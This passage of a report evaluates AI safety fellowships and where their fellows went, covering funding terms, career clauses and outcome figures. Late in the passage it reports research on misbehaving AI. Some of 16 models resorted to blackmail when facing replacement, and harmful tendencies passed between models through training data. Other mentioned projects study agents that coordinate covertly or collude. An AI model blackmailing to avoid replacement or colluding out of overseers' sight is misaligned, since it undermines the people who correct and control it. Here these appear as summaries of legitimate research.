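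| Latest post | From funder and group pages | With prominent careers added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 2 | 5 |
| Other company | 0 | 2 |
| Safety non-profit | 1 | 1 |
| Government | 0 | 0 |
| University | 1 | 5 |
| Unknown | 21 | 12 |

Frontier labs and universities each employ five of the 13 fellows with a known post, or 38%. The other 12 fellows' posts are unknown, so either group's share of the whole class could be anywhere from 20% to 68%. Those 12 probably differ from the rest, because someone who leads a well-known project at OpenAI or teaches at Princeton is easier to find than someone who joined a small company or left research.

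The fellows' first jobs after graduating are too poorly documented to tabulate. Several of those who became professors were postdocs first, so a count taken at graduation would also have placed them at universities.

Where the fellows work says little about whether they work on safety:

| Present work | Fellows | Names |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2 | Hendrycks, Perez |
| Related subjects | 5 | Henderson, Liu, Milli, Raghunathan, Tamkin |
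| Other AI | 6 | Brown, Coleman, Gomez, Lyle, Maddison, Simchowitz |
| Unknown | 12 | |

Of the five at frontier labs, only Perez clearly works on safety. The related subjects include robustness, the social effects of AI, and AI law and policy. A broader definition of safety would move Raghunathan and perhaps Henderson up a row, because much of their work is about stopping models from causing harm. Even if all five moved up, nearly half of the fellows with known work would be doing other kinds of AI research or running companies.

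That would be a poor result for a fellowship meant only for safety researchers, but it is harder to judge by the funder's own criteria. Open Philanthropy wanted people who would think about the long-term effects of AI and act on their conclusions, and someone building reasoning models at OpenAI might be doing that. A goal that broad is very hard to fail, so it is a weak basis for evaluating the programme.

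### Burns and the later classes

Most of the 2021 and 2022 fellows were near the start of their doctorates when they won the fellowship, and an American doctorate takes nearly six years. Any count of where they went next would therefore include mostly people who finished early or left their programs.

Burns, who was about to start at Berkeley when he won in 2021, is the best-known of them. As a student he helped to develop a method for finding out whether a language model internally represents a statement as true, without relying on what it says. The method takes a statement and its negation, reads the model's internal activity for each, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to turn these readings into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻. Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. It only has to make this quantity small:

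(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total is 0.05, whereas two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25.

Such a probe could be useful if a model had learned to repeat its developers' beliefs back to them, the possibility that worried Sam Bowman at New York University. But negating a statement often changes whether a character in the text believes it, as well as whether it is true, so the probe may detect the character's belief instead of the truth.

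By the end of 2023 Burns was at OpenAI, as a lead researcher on an experiment in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one. He had started at Berkeley only about two years earlier, so he had very probably left or interrupted his doctorate. Statistics on graduates don't include people like him. His current workplace is unconfirmed.

Gleave, by contrast, was already in his fifth year when he won in 2022, so the fellowship supported the end of work he had chosen long before. He left for FAR AI in 2023. Jenner and Treutlein were still on Berkeley's list of current students in September 2026. Cassidy Laidlaw, another Berkeley student, deferred his award to 2023. The two Cambridge fellows, Anwar and Lauro Langosco, count as unknown.

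### What the grant can have changed

All the fellows had already started a doctoral programme or were about to, so they did not need Open Philanthropy to get into one. Most were at universities that fund nearly every computing student they admit. Maddison was already a research scientist at DeepMind when he won the fellowship, and Brown had built the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. Four of the 15 fellows in the first two classes had won a best-paper award at a leading conference. Eight of the 25 fellows of 2018 to 2020 had already spent time at Google, DeepMind, Facebook or OpenAI.

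It would therefore be a mistake to credit the grant with their jobs. The grant could more plausibly have changed their choice of subject, through the freedom it gave them and the people they met, but the known cases offer little support for this. Hendrycks was already working on safety when he applied, and Perez was working on a closely related problem. The fellows who began with subjects other than safety, such as Brown, Coleman, Gomez and Simchowitz, are still known mainly for work outside it.

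This fits an obvious objection to the design, that excellent researchers will accept unrestricted money and carry on with what they were doing. But the evidence is thin, because a change of subject would be most visible in the less famous fellows, whose present work is unknown. The fellowship may also have had effects that a job title doesn't show, such as a robot learning professor agreeing to supervise a safety student because of conversations at a fellows' weekend.

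The fellowship may also have helped some safety researchers move faster. A fellow without teaching duties has 20 more hours a week than a teaching assistant. Hendrycks co-founded his non-profit in 2022, the year he finished his doctorate, and was soon funding other people. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered philosophy doctoral students and postdocs $60,000 each to spend January to August 2023 on conceptual problems in the field. He might have done this on a supervisor's grant, but probably with less time.

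The fairest test would compare fellows with the applicants who only just missed out. Both groups had impressed the committee, so a difference in how many later worked on safety would be a reasonable estimate of the grant's effect. Open Philanthropy presumably has the names. The test would still be weak, because there are so few fellows. Suppose someone compared the first 25 with 25 near misses, and about half of each group had gone into safety. The standard error of the difference would be

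√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 25) ≈ 0.14

so the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points either way. The comparison could detect a fellowship that turned a quarter of safety researchers into three-quarters, but it could easily miss one that raised the share by ten points.

Raising the share of fellows who went into safety research by ten percentage points might still have been worth the money. That would mean about four additional safety researchers among the 41 fellows, at $2.2 million each. This looks expensive beside the roughly $200,000 it costs to fund one student who has already decided to work on safety, provided that student couldn't get the money elsewhere. If the grant had redirected a third of the fellows, the cost would be about $650,000 each, which is low compared with the $160 million that Resolution could receive to employ 40 to 80 people, or $2 million to $4 million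 per person.

### The end of the programme and what replaced it

*Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's list of the programme's grants, ends with the 2022 class. The funder does not appear to have published a reason for ending the programme or an evaluation of what the fellows achieved. The programme ended before Open Philanthropy changed its name, so the name change was not the reason.

The funder has closed other fellowships too. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship*, that two-year award for people early in their careers closed to applications in September 2023. The Technology Policy Fellowship has also ended, according to Coefficient Giving's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, which suggests career development funding as an alternative for people interested in AI and biosecurity policy. The funder seems to have moved from named fellowships with yearly classes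 towards one general programme with applications open at any time.

Open Philanthropy had begun to shift money to other early-career support while the fellowship was still running. In 2018 it gave about $159,000 over two years to two AI researchers, as part of an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified" newcomers to technical safety. By February 2022 its support for early-career work and study on the long-term future came to about $4.8 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. That was more than two and a half times the cost of the final fellowship class, though the $4.8 million covered many subjects besides AI.

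Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes the current version, which can pay for a doctorate, a master's degree, an unpaid internship or a few months of independent study. Applicants submit a 250-word description of their plans and a 250-word personal statement, and usually hear back within six weeks. The number of awards is not fixed. Since May 2026, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has helped assess applications, but Coefficient Giving still makes the final decisions.

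Its applicants must show how the degree could lead to a career that reduces catastrophic risk, whereas the old fellowship required only an interest in AI's long-term effects. Coefficient Giving also wants to fund people for whom the money makes a difference, because they can't find enough elsewhere or because their other funding restricts their research or requires them to teach. It may turn down a promising student who has equivalent support, while the fellowship had invited such students to apply.

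Cecil Abungu has a grant for a doctorate on law and AI at Cambridge. He told the funder that without the grant he would probably have needed other work to pay for his studies. Alexandra Souly used her grant to leave a software job at Microsoft and take a master's degree in London. She later interned at CHAI in Berkeley and joined UK AISI, where she now looks for signs of misalignment in frontier models. She got a government safety job without a doctorate, while none of the 13 fellows with a known post works in government. Coefficient Giving chose these stories to advertise the programme, so they don't show how often its grants succeed.

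Unlike the fellowship, the new programme's career grants do not give students a class of fellows to meet or a title that shows future employers they were chosen over hundreds of other applicants. The test of need also favours students whose departments offer less funding. That should bring in students whom the fellowship would have passed over, but it gives the funder less contact with the most sought-after doctoral students at Stanford or Berkeley, who usually have funding already.

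Coefficient Giving can still reach those students through their professors. Its 2025 *Request for Proposals* invites applications for technical safety research, and a professor who wins a grant can usually spend some of it on doctoral students. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it also recommended $2,587,634 over three years for computing equipment at the Berkeley lab of Jacob Steinhardt, who had supervised or co-supervised three of the fellows. That is more than it spent on any class of the fellowship. The computers benefit every student in the lab, including those who would never have won a fellowship, but a student who changes supervisor loses access to them.

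## Fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, the Cooperative AI Foundation and OpenAI

Open Philanthropy let its fellows choose their research topic and their next employer, but three other funders have been more restrictive. The Future of Life Institute funds only research on preventing an AI catastrophe, and it now asks fellows who go on to a frontier lab to give away half their pay. The Cooperative AI Foundation restricts what fellows research but not where they work afterward. OpenAI, itself a frontier lab, offered graduate students a year of funding for safety research shortly before it disbanded the team behind the offer. As of autumn 2026, none of the three is accepting applications for grants that cover a doctoral student's fees and living costs.

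### Terms of the Buterin fellowship

The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety is named after a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who has been a large donor to the Future of Life Institute. The first round opened in September 2021. According to CHAI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), the institute offered $40,000 a year plus $10,000 for research to people starting doctorates in 2022. Within weeks it also let existing students apply if they had no other funding for such research.

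The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship pays the same amounts as Open Philanthropy's, and they have not changed. For the round that closed in November 2025, Oregon State University's notice *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* lists a stipend of up to $40,000, tuition and fees, and a $10,000 research fund at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. The funding lasts five years and can be extended. The institute adjusts the stipend to local conditions in other countries.

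American consumer prices rose by about a fifth between 2021 and 2025, so the stipend buys less than it did. At a private American computing department, where the median research assistant gets $39,050 for nine months, a fellow may be no better off financially than other students, but does not depend on the supervisor's grants. In Britain the fellowship is generous. Its $40,000 is worth roughly £30,000, while the London centre for doctoral training paid £21,200 in 2024.

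That independence has limits. In the round for 2024 entry, the institute required every supervisor to confirm that they would support the student's work on existential safety. A student who changed supervisor needed a new confirmation, and each fellow had to submit a one-page progress report every year. The confirmation may not mean much, because a professor who signs gets a student at almost no cost. But without it, a fellow could join a group and find that nobody wanted to supervise the research the grant funded.

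### What counts as existential safety

The Future of Life Institute defines an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically" curtails humanity's potential, such as extinction. It funds analysis of the most likely ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, and technical research that could reduce the risk to extremely low levels. Research on a model's internal workings qualifies if it helps predict whether the model could act catastrophically in situations unlike its training. Designing goals that give a system no reason to deceive its overseers or amass resources also qualifies, as does protecting advanced AI from hackers.

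The Future of Life Institute will consider some kinds of research only as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. These include making self-driving cars safer, removing racial bias from software that predicts reoffending, and improving AI's general abilities. Most Open Philanthropy fellows in the first four classes would have struggled to meet this requirement, as would the CHAI students who worked on robot collision avoidance.

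In practice the institute seems less strict. Its list of the programme's results includes 11 papers from the Jinesis AI Lab of Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow who is now a professor. Three of them deal with political bias, content moderation in different countries, and whether language models endorse limits on human rights. These three may be part of a larger plan, but an applicant who read only the definition would probably think them out of scope.

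### Half of a fellow's pay

The Future of Life Institute wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest", and it asks everyone who accepts a Buterin fellowship to confirm a statement about later jobs. The statement covers any company that is both "racing to build AGI/ASI" (artificial general intelligence or superintelligence) and "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation". The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, the same five companies that this report counts as frontier labs.

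Fellows acknowledge that the institute considers a move to such a company, "even on a safety team", to be "a net negative for humanity". They also agree that if they take a job at one within two years of completing the fellowship, they will donate half of their gross compensation each month, including stock options and bonuses, to a charity that they and the institute agree on.

Under the clause, a fellow may work at OpenAI but has promised to pay a large sum for doing so. Some summaries wrongly describe the clause as a ban on these jobs, or as a mere acknowledgement of the institute's opinion.

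The wording leaves several things open:

- **When the donations stop.** The two years limit when the job must begin for the promise to apply. No limit is given for how long the donations continue.
- **When the clock starts.** It runs from the end of the fellowship, which may come before the end of the degree. An American who takes the median 5.7 years and has five years of funding has used up more than eight months of the two years by graduation.
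- **What happens to people who leave early.** Someone who gives up the doctorate for a lab, as Collin Burns very probably did, has not obviously "completed" a fellowship. Internships during the doctorate are equally unclear.

The institute does not say when it introduced the clause. The announcements for 2022 and 2024 entry do not include it, which suggests the institute added it in 2024 or 2025. This evidence is weak because notices can be incomplete, and Oregon State's notice for the 2026 round also omits the clause. The class of 2026 is the only one that very probably accepted these terms.

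Enforcing the promise would be difficult. The institute would have to learn what a former fellow earns, and it describes no monitoring, penalty or repayment. A promise made in return for money can be a binding contract, but a court might find this one too vague because the two sides still have to agree on a charity. Many frontier lab jobs are in California, which voids most contracts that restrain people from practising a lawful profession. Courts there have applied this rule to some contracts that only made a job more costly to take. No one appears to have tested the clause in court. For now the promise works mainly as a pledge, which may be enough for people who chose their field on moral grounds.

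### Seventeen fellows and one known job

The institute's current page has 17 doctoral fellows:

| Class | Fellows | Names |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | Usman Anwar (Cambridge), Stephen Casper (MIT), Xin Cynthia Chen (ETH Zurich), Erik Jenner, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan and Johannes Treutlein (Berkeley), Zhijing Jin (now at Toronto) |
| 2023 | 2 | Caspar Oesterheld (Carnegie Mellon), Kayo Yin (Berkeley) |
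| 2024 | 2 | Luke Bailey (Stanford), Angira Sharma (Oxford) |
| 2025 | 2 | Samyak Jain (Berkeley), Jared Moore (Stanford) |
| 2026 | 3 | Yawen Duan (Oxford), Lisa Thiergart (Oxford), Joie Zhang (University of Washington) |

An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's page listed Duan in the class of 2023 at Cambridge. Adding up the classes as first listed would therefore count Duan twice.

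The institute's support fell less after 2022 than the number of new fellows suggests, because Open Philanthropy paid half the cost of five of that year's eight fellows. The institute therefore paid for the equivalent of five and a half awards. It has since supported two or three new students a year across several universities, too few to give any one department a steady supply of fellows.

Only Jin has a confirmed job after the doctorate, as an assistant professor at Toronto, where she can train doctoral students, as a funder hoping to build a field would want. Jenner and Treutlein may still be students at CHAI, and the current jobs of the other five in the 2022 class are unknown, so between zero and seven of the eight could be at frontier labs.

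Casper, Chen and Anwar, fellows at three different universities, helped write a 2023 paper on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings. They may have met through the fellowship's events, though people in a field this small often meet anyway.

It is too early to compare fellows from before and after the clause. If the 2026 class started that autumn, the two at Oxford could finish around 2030 and Zhang around 2032. Even then, three fellows will be too few to show much about the clause's effect. Among CHAI graduates, 35% went first to a frontier lab. If Buterin fellows did so at the same rate without the clause, there would still be a 27% chance (0.65³) that none of a class of three would go first to a frontier lab.

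Postdocs could provide evidence sooner because they reach the job market within a few years. Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* describes an $80,000 stipend and the same promise about later jobs. But the four people it lists received their awards between 2022 and 2024, so they may not have made that promise.

### A fellowship on relations between the US and China

In September 2024 the Future of Life Institute added a doctoral fellowship on how the United States and China could reduce the dangers of competing over AI. According to the institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship pays the same amounts for the same five years and has five fellows. Kayla Blomquist (Oxford), John Ferguson (Cambridge) and Ruofei Wang (University of Southern Denmark) are in the class of 2025. Oskar Galeev (Johns Hopkins) and Kristy Loke (King's College London)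 joined in 2026.

The suggested topics come from political science. One is whether the United States and China could cooperate on AI as rivals have on other dangerous technologies. Contact between scientists helped determine whether the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals, and AI researchers might play a similar part. Another is why AI is harder to control by treaty than missiles, which inspectors can count, when a military AI system may look just like a civilian one. The Oxford Internet Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* describes a thesis on how countries at different levels of AI development use the technology to gain prestige.

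The programme's page omits the promise about frontier labs. Graduates in this subject are more likely to go to think tanks, universities or governments, though the labs also employ policy staff. That may explain the omission, or the institute may not have considered the promise necessary for so few people. None of the five is at a Chinese university, so the programme has so far trained people to study cooperation only from outside China.

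### Cooperative AI and its narrow subject

The Cooperative AI Foundation, an English charity, funds research on AI systems that interact with one another or with several people whose interests conflict. A simple game shows why this is a separate problem from making one system obey its user. Four AI agents each hold $10 for their users and can put any of it into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four, so each agent gets back only 50 cents for every dollar it contributes.

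- If all four keep their money, each has $10.
- If all four contribute everything, each has $20.
- If three contribute and one keeps its money, the one has $25 and the others $15 each.

An agent that perfectly serves its own user keeps the $10 whatever the others do, but when four agents do this, each user ends up with half of what they could have had. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because nothing is wrong with any single agent. Jin's lab reports in one paper that language models trained to reason can become free riders in games of this kind.

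The Cooperative AI Foundation generally refuses work on aligning one system with one person, a rule that would exclude Berkeley's off-switch game. It also ranks projects lower if all the agents share a goal, because it thinks the worst failures arise when goals differ. Reviewers ask how important the results would be, whether the project can succeed, whether someone else would soon do the same work, and whether it might help people build more dangerous systems.

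The Cooperative AI Foundation chose 16 PhD fellows from 177 applications in its first round (*Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*) and 14 from 240 a year later (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*), so the acceptance rate fell from 9.0% to 5.8%. One of the 2026 projects is about the internal circuits that let agents coordinate covertly. Another will build a test environment with decoy agents, which invite other agents to collude and record whether they do.

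The first cohort included several people already in safety groups. Niklas Lauffer, Rachel Freedman and Mark Bedaywi were studying at Berkeley, two of them under Stuart Russell, and Karim Abdel Sadek later joined them at CHAI. Chandler Smith worked for the foundation as a research engineer. Some supervisors had more than one student among the fellows, as with the Open Philanthropy fellowship. Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon supervised two of the 2025 fellows, and Jakob Foerster at Oxford supervised two of the 2026 fellows.

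Lauffer is the only one of the 30 known to have finished, and he was going to Google DeepMind. He won the fellowship when his doctorate was more than half over, so it probably had little influence on his choice of employer. The foundation weighed applicants' "career aspirations" in the first round but dropped this criterion for the second.

### Shrinking support from the foundation

The number of applications rose while the money for each fellow fell:

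| Round | Living costs | Tuition fees | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Up to $40,000 a year for each fellow | Covered if needed | Events and research support |
| 2026 | Up to $40,000 a year for a few "Scholars" | Not covered | Conference, computing and wellbeing budgets for all |
| 2027 | None | None | $7,000 for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing |

In the first round, the Cooperative AI Foundation topped up each fellow's stipend to $40,000 a year and gave nothing to fellows who already received more. A research assistant on the public-university median of $26,000 would get an extra $14,000 a year, and one on the private-university median would get $950. Unlike a flat grant, the top-up gave more to fellows whose departments paid less, and it cost the foundation little when it chose someone from a rich university.

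For 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation limited the top-up to three years and kept it only for "exceptional candidates". It said these candidates ranked in the top 1% of applicants, so two or three of the 14 probably received it. *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website, confirms that fees were no longer covered. The foundation's maximum yearly bill for living costs would have dropped from $640,000 for the first cohort to between $80,000 and $120,000 for the second.

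The latest call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, offers no stipend, so the fellowship no longer pays for a doctorate or replaces a research assistant's salary from a supervisor's grant. The award lasts a year, and fellows can apply to extend it if they keep working on cooperative AI. It is still useful to students who already have a PhD place and a salary, since its $7,000 is more than many supervisors can spare for one student's travel and computing.

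The Cooperative AI Foundation's restriction on subject is much easier to enforce than the Future of Life Institute's promise about jobs. If a student stops working on cooperative AI, the foundation can end their support the next year without going to court. It has no control over students after they graduate.

### OpenAI's year of Superalignment fellowships

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. That December the company announced $10 million in grants for outside research on the problem, with support from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The grants included a one-year, $150,000 fellowship for graduate students, split equally between a stipend and funding for computing and research. Applicants did not need to have worked on safety before.

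For that one year, the $75,000 stipend was nearly twice the Buterin stipend, and the research money was seven and a half times as much. A student could run experiments that few supervisors could have paid for, but would need other funding for the rest of the degree. About half of the roughly 50 awards seem to have gone to graduate students. If 25 students received the full $150,000, the total was $3.75 million, more than Open Philanthropy spent on any class of its fellowship.

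OpenAI suggested topics its own team was pursuing, including how a weak supervisor could train a stronger model, the subject of the experiment Burns had helped to lead. As far as is known, it did not ask fellows to work for the company or to stay away from its competitors. Funding students still helps a company recruit, because it learns who is good at the work it needs and the students learn what the company is interested in.

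The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, three months after applications closed, and OpenAI disbanded the team. It is unclear whether this affected money already promised. A one-year grant would in any case have run out by about the middle of 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have held a second round. This report counts the fellows' destinations as unknown. In 2026 OpenAI instead started a safety fellowship that lasts less than five months and does not lead to a degree.

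A foundation can also change its plans, as the other two funders have. But a company's safety team can disappear because of a dispute unrelated to the students, who then lose their contacts there and any chance of renewal. Relying on company money for a whole doctorate would be a considerable risk for a student.

### The argument over career conditions

A donor who wants research done outside AI companies has reason to care where fellows go next. If a Buterin fellow joins OpenAI after five years, the donor has spent at least $250,000 training an employee for a company that could easily have paid for the training itself. Governments sometimes respond to this problem with a bond, as Singapore does when it pays for some students' degrees in return for several years of public service.

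The institute's own reason is independence, which matters during the doctorate as much as after it. A student who hopes for a job at Anthropic may, perhaps without noticing, hesitate to publish criticism of its safety claims or choose a topic because the company is hiring for it. Halving the reward for joining a lab should make both less likely.

This is a better argument than the one about cost, because donations under the clause could recover the cost. A fellow earning $400,000 a year at a lab would owe $200,000 a year to charity, enough to pay the stipends and research funds of four other students. After 15 months, the donations would exceed the fellow's own $250,000 in funding. If the institute and the fellow chose a safety charity, the programme might gain money each time someone took a job that the institute considers harmful.

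How strongly the clause discourages people depends on what they could earn elsewhere. Ignoring tax, a lab subject to the clause must pay someone more than twice what they would earn in another job to leave them financially better off. That means over $260,000 for someone who could earn the 2023 median for government computing research, $130,000, and over $340,000 for someone who could earn the industry median of $170,000. Frontier labs pay many researchers more than that, so the clause would often reduce the financial advantage of a lab job without removing it.

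Critics can object that the best applicants have the least reason to accept. A strong student at Berkeley or Stanford will usually have other funding, and can decline the fellowship to keep every option open. Students at poorer universities may not have that choice, so the promise most restricts the people who need the money. The institute has continued to fill two or three places a year at well-known universities, but that is weak evidence about who decided not to apply.

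The clause also has a downside if it keeps fellows away from the labs. A lab that wants a safety researcher will hire someone else, who may care less about catastrophic risk or know less about it. Sam Bowman encouraged people to consider safety jobs at the labs for a similar reason. Some experiments are also possible only there.

The two sides disagree mostly about what safety teams achieve. Keeping good people out of a safety team is a mistake if the team can stop or change a dangerous product. But if the team mainly makes the product easier to sell and the company look more responsible, a fellow who joins may do harm even while working on safety in good faith. The institute clearly believes something close to the second view, since it applies the clause to safety teams. Someone who holds the first view should want the clause removed even if it protects students' independence.

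The two-year limit makes the clause weaker than either side's arguments suggest. A fellow could spend two years at UK AISI or as a university postdoc and then join Google DeepMind without owing anything. Several CHAI graduates who had no such incentive also left academia after a postdoc. The clause may therefore change graduates' first jobs more than their latest ones, and a count taken at graduation would exaggerate its effect.

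The clause has little effect on the field. If 35% of fellows would otherwise start at a frontier lab, a class of three contains about one such person. The clause would matter much more if it were copied by a large funder such as Coefficient Giving, whose support for doctoral students does not seem to carry a comparable condition.

### New fellowships and closed ones

The Future of Life Institute will take no applications in autumn 2026 for any of its doctoral or postdoctoral programmes because it wants to reassess their direction (*Fellowships*). It has given no date for reopening applications and has not said whether the review covers the career clause. Existing fellows presumably keep their funding.

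Students applying for doctorates this autumn therefore cannot apply for the Buterin fellowship or the US–China one. The Cooperative AI Foundation is taking applications until 20 December 2026, but only for its travel, computing and wellbeing budgets. Coefficient Giving's career development funding can still pay for a whole doctorate if applicants show that they need it. These limits on funding coincide with a shortage of doctoral places in American departments.

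There were new fellowships as well as cuts in these years. The Cooperative AI and US–China programmes both took their first fellows in 2025, and a fellowship for one doctoral student opened in 2026. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* reports that Mace AI is funding the student, in the University of Virginia's Aikyam Lab, to work on making AI systems safer and easier to understand. The money is tied to that lab, so unlike a Buterin fellow, the recipient could not take it to another university.

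## Short research fellowships as an alternative to the doctorate

Funding for doctorates in AI safety has become scarcer, while funding for research fellowships of a few months has grown. MATS, a non-profit that pairs people with safety researchers for short placements, now runs three rounds a year. Anthropic launched its fellowship as a six-month pilot planned for 10 to 15 people, and has since taken more than 200. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026. None of the three awards a degree, but a fellow can get a mentor, good pay and a publishable project within half a year, so a doctorate has to offer something more to justify several years at a university.

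### Terms and entry requirements

The terms in the table come from MATS's autumn 2026 call, Anthropic's January 2026 job advertisement, and OpenAI's April 2026 announcement. OpenAI promised a monthly stipend and computing support but gave no amounts, so the table uses those in *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. They match Anthropic's exactly, which is plausible because both companies run their fellowships with Constellation, an organisation that hosts safety researchers in Berkeley.

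| | MATS, autumn 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 4 months | Almost 5 months |
| Stipend | $5,000 a month | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week (reported) |
| Computing budget | $8,000 a month | About $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month (reported) |
| Other support | Housing, meals, travel | Workspace, some benefits | Workspace |
| Location | Berkeley or London, rarely remote | Berkeley, London or remote | Berkeley or remote |

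An Anthropic fellow earns about $67,000 in four months, far more than the median research assistant at a private American department earns in nine months. MATS pays less, about $1,150 a week, but its fellows have few living costs. The MATS computing budget is rising, and was $12,000 for the 12-week summer round of 2026, or a little over $4,000 a month. Anthropic's computing budget is about $60,000 per fellow, more than twice what Microsoft gave the whole NYU alignment group.

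These fellowships don't include access to a company's unreleased models. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, and OpenAI's get API credits but can't use its internal systems. Their access to models is therefore no better than that of a doctoral student with a generous grant, but their mentors know which problems the company is facing.

Anthropic's fellows must be fluent in Python and work full-time for four months. They don't need a doctorate, publications or previous machine learning experience. Anthropic selects them through references, technical tests, interviews and a research discussion. OpenAI puts research ability ahead of credentials. MATS looks for people the usual routes overlook, including policy specialists and technical researchers new to machine learning.

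Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows, who must already have, or obtain for themselves, permission to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada. Universities routinely sponsor student visas, and well over half of American computing doctorates go to people on temporary visas. Many foreign students can therefore take up a doctorate more easily than a fellowship, even if the fellowship would suit them better.

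### Former supervisors as mentors

Anthropic's list of possible mentors includes Sam Bowman, who stopped recruiting doctoral students at NYU after he left for the company, and Jan Leike, who used to co-lead the OpenAI team that funded graduate students. It also includes three former Open Philanthropy fellows, Ethan Perez, Alex Tamkin and Collin Burns. Burns's inclusion suggests that he now works at Anthropic. Some of the supervision that universities lost is therefore now available at a company, for four months at a time.

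According to Anthropic, mentors "pitch" ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. This can produce good work quickly. In a project on what they called subliminal learning, fellows used a language model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies also passed between models this way, even after the researchers filtered the data, but only when both models had started from the same base model. A company that trains new models on the output of old ones therefore can't rely on removing objectionable text to keep harmful tendencies from passing between them.

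Other fellows published a tool for tracing some of the steps inside a language model that lead to an answer. Another group tested 16 models in simulated offices and found that some of the models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. These are substantial results for people who needed no research record to apply. But the fellows started from a mentor's idea, so the projects are better evidence of their ability to carry out research than of their ability to choose what to research.

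### Published outcomes

Over 40% of Anthropic's first cohort of fellows reportedly joined the company, but Anthropic's recent pages don't quite confirm this. The company wrote in its January advertisement, and again in the March 2026 version, that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had *received a full-time offer*. In its current call for applications, it says that over 35% of past fellows *joined* Anthropic to work full-time on safety. Both of Anthropic's figures can be true, because people can turn down offers and the later figure covers more cohorts.

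The early percentage also rested on very few people. If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 members, "over 40%" meant at least five of 10 or seven of 15, and one person's decision would have changed the figure by seven to ten points. The later figure is more reliable because it covers more people. If all 200 fellows had finished, more than 70 would have joined the company, but the true number is probably lower because the 200 seem to include people still in the programme. Even so, CHAI has only eight known graduates across all five frontier labs after ten years.

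Anthropic says it has helped many other fellows get safety jobs elsewhere but gives no number, so it is unknown where most of the rest went. The fellowship is also partly a long job interview. Anthropic tells applicants they may be a good fit if they would be interested in a full-time role there, and it might have hired some fellows without the program.

The share of Anthropic fellows with papers has fallen too, from over 80% in the early 2026 advertisements to over 65% now. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, and Anthropic changed its wording from "produced papers" to "published work", so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the research got worse. Future figures will be harder to interpret because the programme has widened. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a September 2026 careers office notice, lists five tracks, two of which (reinforcement learning and the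 performance of machine-learning systems) are not obviously about safety.

MATS has a longer record. It had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 round, and reported that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded safety start-ups. Both percentages cover only people who finished before 2025, according to a MATS mailing-list notice for the same round. The 80% figure doesn't separate jobs at frontier labs from those at non-profits, in government or at universities.

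In an earlier survey in 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four rounds, or 46% of them. Of these respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One was working on making AI more capable. Together, the first two groups made up 78% of respondents, or about 56 of the roughly 157 alumni. The share of all alumni doing such work could therefore range from 36%, if no nonrespondents were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. Counting independent researchers also inflates these figures a little, because some people describe themselves that way while looking for a job.

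### MATS and the doctorate together

MATS does not appear to publish a count of alumni who start, pause or leave a doctorate. It has published participants' qualifications on arrival, which show that many do both a doctorate and the fellowship. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported that of the 60 participants in summer 2023, 10% were in a doctoral programme and 13% already had a doctorate, about 14 people in total. MATS found that of the 63 participants the following winter, 48% were studying for a degree of some kind and 10% had a doctorate.

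The 2024 survey describes a few anonymous cases. One person had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into part of it. Another was a first-year graduate student at Oxford. A third was about to join Anthropic and would pause a doctorate "for the foreseeable future". One student reported that going away to work on something unrelated had slightly hurt their relationship with their supervisor.

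A placement before a doctorate seems to cause fewer problems. It can lead to a reference and a paper for the application, as CHAI's internships do, and people can find out whether they like research before committing to years of it. Thomas Bush, for example, went from MATS to a doctorate at Oxford.

### Gleave's case for the doctorate

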